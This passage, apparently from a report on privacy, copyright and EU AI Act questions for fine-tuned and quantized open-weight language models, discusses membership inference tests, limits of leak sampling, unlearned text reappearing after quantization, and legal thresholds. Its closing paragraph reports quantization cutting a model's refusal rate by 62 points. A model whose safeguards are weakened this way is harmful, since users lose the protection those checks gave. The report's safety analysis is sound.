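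Membership inference requires the most computation of these tests, because the strongest attacks involve training many comparison models. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less computationally demanding estimate for developers, who know which records they used. It compares the model's losses on training records with its losses on unseen ones. Across five GPT-2 models with up to a billion weights, the AUC of this comparison predicted the success rate of the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which needed 127 comparison models, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points.

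The method estimates LiRA's success at a low false-positive rate. Dodd and colleagues connect this measure to the GDPR's standard and to 2025 guidance from the UK's data protection regulator. Before using the method, a company would have to check that the estimate also works for fine-tuned, quantized models.

A test that finds no leaks can't rule out a low leak rate. AWQ copies of Llama-3.2-1B leaked none of 500 planted secrets, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.7%. At that rate, about 350 of 50,000 customers would be affected, and the Board's standard applies to each customer. To show by sampling alone that fewer than 1 in 10,000 records leak, a tester would need to plant about 30,000 records and extract none. Real details usually leak less often than secrets repeated up to 100 times, but a determined attacker could try harder than the test did. The Board notes that passing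 a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

Most companies will be safer treating the model as personal data. They can then limit access to the files, delete the bf16 checkpoint when they no longer need it, and record their reasons and test results. They can also replace names and account numbers before training. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite their own companion study, in which this reduced the exposure of identifiers by 40% to 61%.

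If the company uses unlearning to remove a customer's emails after an erasure request, it should test the model again after quantization, because 4-bit rounding can bring unlearned text back. Retraining from the original open-weight model on data that excludes those emails avoids this problem and takes much less compute than training from scratch.

If the original model's developer used personal data unlawfully and the model still contains that data, the Board also expects the company to have made an appropriate check before deployment. This could include checking the sources of the data and any ruling by a regulator or court.

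### Copyright in memorized text

Two rulings in November 2025 reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights can be a copy of a protected work. In a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court held that memorized song lyrics were reproduced in the model's weights, because simple prompts could retrieve them. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store or reproduce the pictures. Both were first-instance decisions, and neither depended on quantization.

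Under the Munich court's reasoning, the number of bits should matter less than whether the text can still be retrieved. A 4-bit version of a model that still reproduces the lyrics would probably count as a copy of them, as the original model would. A version that no longer reproduces them under greedy decoding would be a harder case, because sampling or a different prompt might still recover the words. The London court's reasoning gives less support to the claim that a model is a copy, but the court found that the model in that case did not contain the works, so its reasoning doesn't settle the position of a language model that can reproduce most of a novel.

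For the company in the example, the greater copyright risk probably comes from books and articles that the original model memorized. Extraction tests on customer emails wouldn't detect that text. If the company shares its quantized model outside the firm, it also distributes any memorized text that remains.

### Modified models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

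Fine-tuning on emails falls far below that threshold. Kapelinski and Kreutz's training processed at most 6,575 × 512 × 5 = 16.8 million tokens. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens, and 16.8 million is less than 0.002% of even one trillion. Post-training quantization uses even less, as their AWQ calibration processed at most 65,536 tokens. On this criterion, neither step would make the company a provider of a general-purpose model, although it could have other duties under the Act depending on what it uses the model for.

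The amount of computation used to quantize a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour changes. AWQ needs almost no computation, yet the refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B fell by 62 percentage points. The compute threshold can therefore exempt a company from a provider's duties even when the original provider's safety results no longer describe the model the company runs.
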